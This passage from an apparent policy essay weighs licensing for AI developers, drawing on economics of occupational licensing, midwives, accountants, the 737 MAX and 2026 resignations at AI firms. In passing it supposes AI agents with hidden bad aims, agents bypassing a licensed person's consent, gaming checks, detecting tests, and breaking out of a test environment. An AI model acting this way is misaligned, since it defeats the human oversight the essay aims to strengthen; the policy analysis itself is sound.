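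This rule would soon fail at a frontier developer if applied literally. An engineer whose agents produce 45 times as much code cannot read it all as carefully as a structural engineer checks a drawing. One licence holder could nominally supervise thousands of agents, but the seal would then mean very little. The engineer also cannot rely without limit on other AI systems to review the code, because they could miss flaws they share with the agents that wrote it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the worst case, in which a firm uses a model with hidden bad aims to build new models or monitor the firm's security.

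A personal licence can still cover decisions that people don't delegate to AI agents. Under nuclear rules, staff may operate equipment outside the main controls that can change a reactor's power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator. An AI developer could similarly let agents write code and run small experiments freely, but require an approved person's consent before agents began a large training run, gained access to a frontier model's weights or changed the systems that monitor them. The firm's licence would have to require technical controls that prevent agents from bypassing that consent, since an engineer cannot guarantee this alone.

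For a licence holder who supervises AI agents, skill at writing training code matters less than the ability to limit what the agents may do, design checks that they cannot easily game, and recognise a suspiciously good result. Supervising agents also changes what counts as misconduct. In a malpractice suit, the question is usually whether a professional did the work competently, but under the British rule for senior managers it is whether they took reasonable steps to prevent a failure. The second standard suits someone who supervises work that no person could do or check in full.

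Automation therefore weakens the case for licensing every engineer, because fewer of them do the work a traditional examination would test. It strengthens the case for licensing the firm and approving the people who control its most dangerous decisions. Those two licences are the best place to start for frontier developers, with licensed assessors to follow once their qualifications reliably show competence. The regulator should reserve approval of individual models for cases with published criteria, since approval alone would come too late to prevent theft or misuse inside the company.

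| Who or what needs the licence | What the licence can control | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI engineer | Minimum training; individual carelessness; people dismissed for misconduct who look for work at another firm | Executives' decisions; company security; work by AI agents; internal research, if the law exempts it |
| Named officers | Who approves training, internal use, release and safety tests; failure to supervise people or agents | Dangers hidden from the officers; decisions by executives whom the law leaves out |
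| The firm | Security, staffing, internal use of models, research before release, limits on AI agents | Developers below the threshold; individuals who move to another firm |
| The model | Whether and how a particular model is released, and to whom | Theft or misuse before review; risks from combining models; changes that do not count as a new model |
| The outside assessor | The competence and independence of the people who check safety claims | Anything the developer conceals or excludes from the assessment; the decision to release despite a bad report |

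## Setting the entry bar: effects on quality, supply and price

If a few people at each frontier developer need a licence to start a large training run or approve a safety test, someone has to decide what they must know to qualify. A high standard keeps out careless people, but it also keeps out some capable ones and raises the pay of those who qualify. Economists have measured these effects in occupations from midwifery to accounting. Most of their theory concerns buyers who cannot judge the quality of a service, but the worst harm from frontier AI would fall on people who are not customers.

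### How a minimum standard can revive a market

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained how hidden quality can destroy a market. His example was used cars, but the argument applies equally well to services. Suppose providers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each provider will work for a price equal to their quality, and buyers value a service at 1.5 times its quality. If buyers could see quality, every provider could strike a deal that left both sides better off, but buyers know only the average quality.

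At a price of 80, every provider with a quality of up to 80 offers to work. Their average quality is 40, which is worth 60 to a buyer, so nobody pays 80. If the price drops to 60, the providers above 60 leave, the average falls to 30, and the service is worth only 45. At any price p, the average quality on offer is p/2, which buyers value at only 0.75p, so no one trades, even though every possible deal would have benefited both sides.

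Suppose the government bans anyone with quality below 50. At a price of 100, all the remaining providers offer to work, their average quality is 75, and buyers value the service at 112.5, so trade resumes. If there are more buyers than providers, buyers bid the price up to 112.5.

The ban shuts out half the providers. A provider with a quality of 40 would work for 40, and a buyer who could see that quality would pay up to 60. In this extreme example, the excluded providers had no customers to lose. In most real markets, buyers know something about quality, so a quality floor takes work away from some providers, and their customers must pay more or go without.

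A lower floor would do better. With a floor of L, average quality at price p is (L + p)/2, which buyers value at 0.75(L + p). That is at least p as long as p is no more than 3L, so a floor of one third of the scale is just high enough to bring in everyone above it.

| Floor | Qualities on sale | Price | Share of the possible gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No trade | 0% |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 32% |
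| 33⅓ | 33⅓ to 100 | 100 | 89% |
| 50 | 50 to 100 | 112.5 | 75% |
| 80 | 80 to 100 | 135 | 36% |

As the quality floor rises, the price keeps rising even after the gains from trade have started to fall. A provider with a quality of 90 makes a profit of 10 when the floor is 33⅓, 22.5 when it is 50 and 45 when it is 80. Providers who are sure to pass an entry examination therefore have a reason to want it to be harder than the public needs.

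Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) reached a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which price also depends on the number of providers. When buyers cannot see quality at all, some minimum standard is better than none, but a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, a minimum standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, will not buy much less if the price rises, and can get better quality at little extra cost. Medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality is common but showed that it does not by itself justify a minimum standard. Under different assumptions about providers' costs, licensing can do more harm than good.

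Leland also acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing. In the example, a certificate for everyone above 50 would revive their trade as well as a ban would, without prohibiting anyone from working. Adding a lower grade, for qualities from 20 to 50, would help still more. The average quality in that group is 35, which buyers value at 52.5, so everyone in it could find work. Anyone arguing for compulsory licences therefore has to explain why a trustworthy certificate is not enough.

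### The case against licensing

Milton Friedman made this objection in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He called the main argument for licensing "strictly paternalistic" because it assumes that people cannot choose for themselves (quoted in Healthcare Economist). He thought that professions used licensing to keep out competitors, and that certification could give buyers the information they needed. The health economist Uwe Reinhardt wrote that economists typically lean towards this view (quoted in Econlib).

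George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explained why legislatures agree to restrict entry to an occupation. Each member of the occupation gains a lot from the restriction, while each customer loses a little, so only the members organise. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an early chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, noted that complaints about unlicensed practice did not come from consumers.

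Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that licence holders earn 11 to 18 per cent more than unlicensed workers, about as much as union members gain over non-members. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than the others, although there was evidence that strict rules made basic dental work more expensive. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports both results. In a 1990 review for the Federal Trade Commission, Cox and Foster also found that licensing often raised prices and that many restrictions did not seem to improve quality.

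A licence can leave customers worse off even when it keeps out real charlatans. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen modelled this case and argued that customers may lose more from reduced competition and higher prices than they gain in protection (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Regulating Charlatans Could Hurt Consumers*).

### Midwives and maternal deaths

The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from American midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began requiring them to be licensed. Women usually gave birth at home with one attendant, so a change in midwives' skills could show up directly in maternal deaths.

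Anderson and colleagues compared changes in maternal deaths between states that introduced midwife licensing and states that did not. They allowed for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as the rules for doctors and the quality of water and milk. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, at a time when about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Midwives attended about 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If licensing left that share unchanged, the death rate among their patients fell by about 18 per cent.

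General improvements in hygiene don't seem to explain this pattern. They should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, but the laws had no similar association with those deaths. Infant deaths seem to have fallen too, especially among non-white babies, whose mothers used midwives more often. Anderson and colleagues are less certain of that result because there were many other campaigns to reduce infant deaths at the time.

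The requirements were mostly modest. In some states midwives could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse. Wisconsin required more, including graduation from a recognised school and an examination. One surviving exam paper has twelve questions, such as how to tell whether a baby is in a normal position and what the symptoms of kidney trouble are. Much of the teaching concerned cleanliness, what not to do and when to call a doctor. Deaths fell further in states that required graduation from a midwifery school, and in cities, where enforcement was probably stricter.

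Licensing did not measurably reduce the number of professional midwives, though census figures do not include the neighbours and relatives who helped informally at births. The laws came out of a self-interested campaign by doctors, who blamed midwives for childbed fever even though doctors were more likely to carry the infection from their other patients. The laws were still useful, so a licence for AI staff could be worth having even if the largest developers lobbied for it.

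### Higher bars in occupations that were already established

The results are much worse for many modern licences. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants, who are licensed in Minnesota but not in neighbouring Wisconsin. They used national survey data to compare pay, hours and employment across states and occupations with different shares of licensed workers. When an occupation goes from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed in a state, wages rise by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but employment falls by 29 per cent.

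They then estimated whether the improvement in quality was worth the cost. Buyers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, but the increase covered only 80 per cent of the rise in prices. Higher wages covered only about 60 per cent of what the required training cost workers. Licensing destroyed about 12 per cent of the value that the occupation created for workers and customers, and workers bore 70 per cent of the loss. Existing workers often avoid this loss because new laws exempt them from the training, which helps explain why they support licensing.

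Kleiner and Soltas warn that these averages do not measure the effects of licensing doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. But they found that buyers valued a licence more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern holds in universally licensed occupations, licensing raises what buyers there will pay by 50 per cent, enough to make it worthwhile. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that states may have chosen reasonably well which occupations to license first.

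*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied how customers chose professionals, using data on more than a million requests for work such as painting and home renovation, made through an American website over eight months. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge after checking it, typically about six days later. The delay varied more or less at random, so any change in hiring when the badge appeared should have been due to the badge. Hiring did not detectably change at that point, but it jumped when a professional received a first review. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 per cent of customers named a licence among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

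Customers could ignore licences and still benefit from them if the law kept bad workers off the site. Farronato and colleagues therefore compared states with stricter and looser rules for the same occupations. Stricter rules went with fewer bids and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more customers returning to the site. In the published version (2024), they also report some evidence that customers treat reviews as a substitute for licences. But a customer may give five stars to wiring that causes a fire ten years later. The study's measures could therefore miss the failures that matter most in AI, since the researchers accept that they may not capture long-term dangers, harm to other people, or rare but serious mistakes.

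### Accountants and the fifth year of study

Accountants are closer to AI evaluators, since they check companies' claims for people outside the company. American states used to require 120 credit hours of college study, usually four years, for a licence as a certified public accountant. From the 1980s they raised this to 150 hours, in effect adding a fifth year. The profession's main association had promoted the change while Congress was threatening new regulation, and promised that it would improve audit quality.

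States adopted the rule at different times, so *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) could compare universities before and after the change. The number of first-time candidates for the licensing examination fell by 15 per cent. Those who stayed away included strong candidates, who would have passed all four papers at one sitting, as well as weak ones. Able people have other good careers open to them, so they give up more by spending an extra year on study.

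Barrios also followed the careers of more than 23,000 accountants through their online résumés. Those who had met the new requirement did not get promoted faster or stay longer at their firms or in public accounting. Career success is an imperfect measure of whether someone catches fraud, but Barrios showed that it was related to the quality of audits in a state. The requirement likely failed in part because candidates could fill the extra hours with almost any college course. It measured time spent in education, and an examination already tested what candidates knew.

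Later work found further drawbacks. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that entry fell 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others, and linked the difference to family income and financial aid. Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants* reports that the rule did not reduce misconduct. It also describes a March 2026 paper by Anthony Le and Parth Shah, which found that accountants earned less and were less likely to move to other kinds of work in states that required more of the study to be in accounting, because specialised training gave them fewer alternatives and their employers more bargaining power. At least half the states have now created routes into the profession that replace some of the study with experience.

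### When a licence improves quality

Nobody had regulated the midwives before, so the first rules could remove very bad practice. Their training was short and covered a few specific habits that prevented deaths. The accountants' rule, by contrast, added a long and loosely defined requirement to an existing examination. Anderson and colleagues observe that most earlier health studies also looked at small changes to existing rules and found little effect.

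Farronato and colleagues, however, cite evidence that stricter rules for teachers improved quality, though mainly in high-income areas. Some studies that found no improvement may have used measures too crude to detect one. The evidence still suggests that a regulator should require a skill only if it can name the failure that the skill prevents, and that it should be suspicious of requirements that consist of years or credits.

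No law sets a minimum standard for the people who develop AI, just as none did for midwives in states that had not yet licensed them. The difference is that AI employers already select their staff very carefully, so a test of general ability would add little at a frontier developer. Any gain would have to come from skills that employers neglect when hiring, such as noticing when a safety test is worthless.

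### Harm to people who are not buyers

The argument from hidden quality concerns buyers who pay for a bad service without knowing it. Even if every premise were true, it would not justify licensing frontier developers, because many of their business customers can judge the products for themselves, and published test results and a voluntary certificate would probably be enough for the rest.

Catastrophic harm is a different problem, which remains even when buyers are fully informed. Suppose a provider will work for 60, the buyer values the service at 90, and the work does 40 of damage to strangers. The two parties gain 30 between them, so they go ahead, and society as a whole loses 10. Because the buyer does not bear the damage, the buyer's willingness to pay is no guide to how high the entry bar should be.

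Licensing is only one response to such harm. If an injured person can sue and the company can pay, the threat of damages gives the company a reason to be careful and lets it choose how. That threat is much weaker if the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or if nobody can trace the harm to its source. A government then has good reason to act before the harm occurs. To justify an entry standard, it must also show that individual competence affects the risk and that a test can identify who has it.

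Economic studies of licensing mostly leave out harm to third parties. Kleiner and Soltas assume there is no such harm so that they can measure what buyers gain, but they name it as a separate reason to license some occupations, giving the example of passers-by at a building site. Barrios notes that accountants are licensed partly to protect investors, who rely on audits but do not choose the auditor. The accountants' experience is therefore the most relevant warning, because a rule with a sound justification still failed to improve the quality of accountants.

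When the stakes are large, even a slight reduction in risk can be worthwhile. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a licensing scheme that costs $100 million a year pays for itself by cutting the annual probability of that catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the same arithmetic could justify almost any precaution. The regulator should ask whether the money and the researchers' time would reduce the risk further if developers spent them on better security or more testing.

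### What an AI examination could test

An examination for the people who approve training runs and safety tests could copy the midwives' emphasis on danger signs and when to stop. Examiners could give candidates a realistic safety report with planted faults, such as evaluators giving up too soon when trying to draw out a dangerous ability, or test questions that had appeared in the model's training data. Candidates would have to find the faults, say how much each one weakens the report's conclusion, and decide whether the work may continue. Another exercise could present a model that behaves well in a test but shows signs of having detected that it was being tested.

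This exam would test judgement better than written questions about machine learning, which candidates could answer with help from an AI system. It would be harder to mark fairly, because experts disagree about how strong the evidence of safety must be. Examiners could base the pass mark only on errors that nearly all experts recognise and leave the disputed cases for training. A pass would then show only that the candidate can spot known mistakes, and this limit should be stated on the certificate.

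Parts of the examination would date quickly. Candidates who qualified in early 2024 might have learned that the amount of computation used in training was a good guide to a model's abilities, but the o1 models weakened that rule in September. Methods of attacking safeguards change even faster. Other knowledge lasts longer, such as how to design a fair experiment, how to restrict access to a model's weights, and what the law requires after an incident. A sensible scheme would test the lasting knowledge once and the rest every year, in a short exercise based on recent failures. The two-year cycle for nuclear operators would be too slow, because AI models change much faster than reactors.

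The regulator would need people who know the newest models to write these exercises, and most such people work for the developers. It could borrow staff from several firms and from government testing bodies, but let none of them set the pass mark. Leland's result is a reason not to let existing licence holders make that decision.

### Scarce researchers and established firms

Nobody has measured how an entry standard would affect the supply of frontier researchers. The 29 per cent fall in employment that Kleiner and Soltas found comes from whole occupations with far more workers and lower pay, so it should not be applied directly to this group. The accountants' experience is more worrying, because if an extra year of study turned away strong candidates for accounting, it would probably turn away many AI researchers, who give up much more pay for each year they do not work. Some would take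 jobs in countries without the requirement.

How much an entry requirement reduces supply depends mostly on how long the preparation takes and how many people need it. A week's course and a day's examination for the few people who approve dangerous decisions would hardly affect supply. A compulsory degree in AI safety for every engineer would delay thousands of people and exclude those who came to the field from physics or taught themselves. Safety research could suffer most, because the field is young and still depends on newcomers.

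Le and Shah's finding raises a further problem for licensing, which is supposed to help engineers resist an employer who wants to cut corners. Engineers who have spent years earning a qualification that only a handful of companies value will find it harder to leave. A short training period that teaches skills also useful to security firms, universities and government would make it easier for them to refuse to cut corners.

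A licence would benefit established developers in some ways. Their current staff might receive it automatically, as existing workers often do under new licensing laws, and the companies could spread the cost of training over more projects than a new company could. The greatest danger is a rule that candidates must have worked on a frontier model. Only the existing developers can provide that experience, so they would decide who could qualify to work for their future competitors.

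An AI developer is an employer, so it does not want its workers to be scarce and expensive. Unlike a guild of doctors, a large AI company might therefore lobby for an easy examination, along with costly requirements that only new firms would struggle to meet. A regulator can guard against both by refusing to grant licences automatically, opening the examination to anyone regardless of degree or employer, and accepting supervised experience at universities and independent testing groups.

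The government should also find out whether the examination works before making it compulsory. Staff at several developers could take it voluntarily, and the regulator could then plant errors in routine safety reports and record who caught them. If staff with high marks caught no more errors than the rest, the examination would only keep people out, and the government should not require it.

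## Making professional duties hold against an employer's orders

An engineer who has passed a licensing examination may see that a safety test is worthless and still approve it because her employer wants to release the model. A licence protects the public only if she can refuse without serious harm to her career and the firm can't easily get the approval from someone else.

### Why one refusal achieves little

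Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, give the example of a company building a tool to guide hiring decisions. Its developers realise that the tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing this may make it perform worse. They tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Society would be best off if every developer refused to build such a tool, but a developer who refuses alone may lose her job while the company builds it anyway. Developers have often asked the three researchers at conferences whether to take that risk.

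Suppose a firm tells an engineer to approve a dangerous model. In this invented example, preventing the harm is worth 15 to her, and she would lose 10 in pay and prospects by refusing. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the firm will find someone else to approve the model, her refusal has only a 10 per cent chance of preventing the harm. The expected benefit of refusing is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, which is less than the 10 she would lose, so she approves the model.

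Now suppose a licence cuts the chance of replacement to 20 per cent and reduces her loss from refusing to 4. The expected benefit of refusing rises to 15 × 0.8 = 12, which is more than the loss, so she refuses.

| | Chance of replacement | Expected benefit of refusing | Cost of refusing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 90% | 1.5 | 10 | −8.5 |
| Job protection only | 90% | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 |
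| Fewer willing replacements only | 20% | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| Both | 20% | 12 | 4 | +8 |

In this example, protecting her job does not change her decision unless she also becomes harder to replace. Laws that only forbid retaliation may therefore produce fewer refusals than their supporters expect.

Strümke and colleagues propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, and a code of conduct that national associations of developers would maintain. If a developer refused an order that violated the code, the employer would gain little by replacing them, because the replacement would have to follow the same code. Luegenbiehl and Davis made the same argument about engineers. Strümke and colleagues base their model on medicine, though they concede that medical codes do not protect doctors completely and that codes for AI might achieve less than they hope.

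### What a licence would have to change

To make it unlikely that a firm could replace an engineer who refuses, the law would have to reserve the decision for licence holders. Otherwise the firm could hand it to an unlicensed manager, an office abroad or an AI agent. The code would also have to be specific enough for other licence holders to reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and they would have to expect to lose their licences if they approved what it forbids. To reduce the harm to the engineer from refusing, the law would have to protect her pay and position, or other employers would have to be willing to hire her.

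Licensing might not stop an employer even if most licence holders would refuse an improper order. If a firm can ask ten licence holders, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, so the firm is almost as free as it would be without licensing. To keep the overall chance at 20 per cent, each person's chance of giving in would have to be only about 2 per cent.

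A regulator can avoid relying on such discipline by stopping firms from asking one licence holder after another until someone approves. Once the responsible licence holder had refused in writing, the firm could not ask anyone else to sign until an independent reviewer had examined her reasons. The review would need a short deadline, because some refusals will be mistaken and one overcautious engineer should not be able to block a safe product for months.

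### Oaths

The easiest way to strengthen a professional duty is to have people swear to it. Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would promise, among other things, to improve human life and not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. The promise to improve human life is too vague to settle a dispute with an employer. The promise about tools is quite strict, because it could rule out any model whose weights will be published, since the developer cannot take them back.

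In *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, D'Agostino (2022) found researchers and technologists divided over the idea. A digital health adviser called an oath a "feel good" tactic, while a visiting researcher at Google thought it would formalise the community's standards. D'Agostino notes that the medical oath did not stop doctors from experimenting on prisoners in Nazi camps.

There is better evidence that oaths can make people more honest. The psychologist Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people in a game where players could make money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, and the best nearly halved evasion. No manager was telling the players to cheat, so the effect may not hold against an employer's orders. The players took the oath just before their decision, so a declaration on each safety report might work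 better than a ceremony at graduation.

In the example, an oath may lead an engineer to value preventing harm more, but it does not make her harder to replace or reduce what she loses by refusing. With a 90 per cent chance of replacement and a loss of 10, she would refuse only if she valued preventing the harm at more than 100.

In 1975, Grace Pierce, a physician at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to testing a diarrhoea medicine on children because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued, citing the Hippocratic oath. In 1980, New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a company may not dismiss an employee for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes supply that mandate. It ruled against Pierce because the oath was too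 general to forbid the research. An AI code would need specific rules, such as "do not approve a model whose required tests are incomplete", to give an engineer a better case.

### The engineer's seal

A seal attaches an engineer's name to a particular design. The Hyatt Regency walkway collapse killed 114 people. The original design hung two walkways from the same long steel rods, but the fabricator changed it so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. According to Sharma, an engineer approved the change verbally and assumed that the colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. Missouri later revoked two engineers' licences.

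The engineers had been careless, but no employer had ordered them to approve a design they thought unsafe. The case therefore supports using a seal to make one engineer answer for a whole design, but it is much weaker evidence that a seal helps an engineer resist pressure.

An engineer who resists an employer's orders gets help mainly from outside the firm. A city will usually refuse a building permit for a large structure if the drawings lack an engineer's seal, so the firm cannot go ahead without one. An AI developer needs no such permit to release a model over the internet. For a seal to have the same force there, someone outside the company would have to refuse to proceed without it. For example, a data-centre operator could be forbidden to start a very large training run until it had received a licence holder's signed approval.

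### Malpractice and the customary standard of care

Sharma expects the threat of malpractice suits to give engineers a reason to refuse orders that breach their professional duties. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if the doctor would have to treat them negligently. Likewise, if the AI engineering profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to publish them. An engineer could tell her manager that obeying would expose both of them to a lawsuit, which is easier than saying she disagrees with the company's strategy.

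This depends on the profession having a custom she can cite, because courts in malpractice cases largely defer to expert witnesses on what competent members of the field do. AI development has few settled customs, which is one reason Choi doubts the standard. Until licensing helps create them, custom may favour the employer. If engineers at every leading firm release models after a week of testing, an engineer who insists on a month can't cite custom in her support, while one who approves the release has a good defence.

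Malpractice suits also come late, because nobody can sue over a catastrophe until it happens, and the engineer has to decide whether to obey before then. California law further weakens the threat of a lawsuit by generally requiring employers to cover an employee's losses from following their directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. For most engineers at a frontier developer, the risk of losing a licence would probably be a stronger reason to refuse than the risk of paying damages.

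### Reporting colleagues and reporting up the company

Professions also expect their members to report misconduct. Sharma wants AI engineers to report colleagues to a licensing board for failures such as not checking training data for privacy violations. An engineer who refused to approve a model could report a colleague who then approved it, and the risk of being reported should make colleagues less willing to approve it.

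Doctors often fail to report incompetent colleagues. In a survey of American doctors that Catherine DesRoches and colleagues published in 2010, 17 per cent personally knew of an incompetent colleague at their hospital or practice, and about a third of those had not reported it. Some thought someone else was dealing with the problem, some thought nothing would happen if they reported it, and some feared retribution. AI researchers may be even more reluctant, because they work in small teams and depend on each other for references.

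Lawyers have a duty that deals more directly with employers. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a company's lawyer owes loyalty to the company, not to its executives. If she knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury, she must usually take the matter to someone more senior, and if necessary to the board. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to write a similar rule for lawyers who advise public companies on securities. Since 2003, these lawyers have had to report evidence of a serious violation to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive, and then to the board or one of its committees if those officers do not respond properly.

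This duty gives a junior lawyer a reason to go over her manager's head without seeming disloyal. In the Law Gazette, the barrister Jacob Turner and the former solicitor Tristan Goodman write that lawyers encourage even their most junior colleagues to question superiors, and they want the same for AI developers. But a report to the board achieves little if the directors already support the decision. And the American rules protect the company and its investors, not the public.

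A duty to speak up does not guarantee protection from retaliation either. In 1985 Roger Balla, a lawyer at the medical supplier Gambro, told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of kidney dialysis equipment that did not meet federal standards. The company dismissed him, and he told the Food and Drug Administration, which seized the equipment. In 1991 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue for retaliatory dismissal, partly because a lawyer's ethical duties already required him to report the danger. California and some other states allow such suits in limited circumstances, but an AI statute should state explicitly that anyone with a duty to refuse or report can sue an employer who punishes them for it.

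### The 737 MAX and divided loyalty

Boeing's 737 MAX is a good test of what happens when a company's employees also exercise public authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees approve some designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these "authorised representatives" were supposed to put the regulator's requirements first, but Boeing selected, paid and managed them. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed such representatives itself, and they reported to its engineers.

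The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee, several authorised representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the software activated, killing 346 people.

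In a 2016 survey of Boeing's representatives, which the committee also obtained, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The representatives had technical knowledge, official authority and a duty to the public, roughly what a licence would give an AI safety officer. For some of them, this evidently did not outweigh their dependence on Boeing.

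Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each representative at large manufacturers, protects their right to speak to the agency directly, and penalises managers who interfere with them. The changes helped, but an expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it used to decide whom to lay off first. An AI law should therefore cover pay and promotion as well as dismissal. A firm should need the agreement of someone outside its management to cut the pay of the few people who approve dangerous decisions, or to remove them.

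The Challenger, Hyatt and Boeing cases also show that pressure is only one cause of failure. Robert Lund of Morton Thiokol knew of the danger and gave in to pressure, while the Hyatt engineers did not check the design. Boeing's representatives apparently did not always see it as their job to pass bad news to the regulator. A right to refuse orders helps only someone in Lund's position. The others needed a duty to check or report, and a real prospect of punishment if they neglected it.

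### Dissent at AI firms

AI staff began to organise around similar demands in June 2024. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies that might be at fault. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

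They asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, not to withhold vested shares from critics, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Until that channel existed, employees should be free to go public. The threat of losing shares was real. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring without signing a non-disparagement agreement, and expected to lose equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After press reports, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares.

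California turned some of these demands into law with SB 53, a 2025 act that also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers may not use rules or contracts to stop employees from disclosing activities that pose a catastrophic risk, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates and brief the board every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and seek a court order to stop it.

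Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. When employees report a catastrophic risk that does not involve a breach of the law, the bill protects only those responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is negligible for a company with revenue of over $500 million. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. They were removed from the bill by amendment, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

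The new protection in SB 53 also lets an engineer tell the state's Attorney General that a planned release is dangerous, but it does not entitle her to stop working on it. California's general labour law does protect an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal. A licensing statute could build on this by making it illegal to release a model without the required approval or tests. An engineer who refused to help with such a release would then have legal protection without having to persuade a court that her estimate of the danger was right.

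Workers in some other industries have a broader right to refuse. Federal rules require operators of offshore oil rigs in US waters to let anyone who sees an imminent danger stop the work without fear of reprisal. A similar rule at a frontier developer would suit a sudden emergency, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment. It would be harder to apply to a planned release, where the danger may be distant and experts disagree about it.

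### Leaving, staying and speaking out

Several of the staff who objected publicly in 2026 did so by resigning. In February, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research left, warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That same week, an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of gambling with people's lives.

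Coxon's departure differed from earlier ones because people who stayed at Anthropic supported him openly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had already called in July for tools to slow automated AI development.

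A resignation may help the public, since Coxon's drew Congress's attention, but it also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. One of its organisers, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin, urged staff to consider how to use their leverage by staying. A licence would give that leverage a legal basis, because a company could not release a model until certain employees had agreed.

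But a safety licence would not cover every objection. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) reports that Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in October over its military work, after helping to organise a protest and taking leave as a personal "sick-out". Her objection concerned how people choose to use AI, not whether a model had passed its tests. A profession could write rules about military work, but its members disagree about that far more than about faking a safety report. A licence should protect refusals based on the profession's code, but protecting every decision of conscience would give each employee a veto over company policy.

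By November, the concern had spread to models the companies had not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even when this hurts the company.

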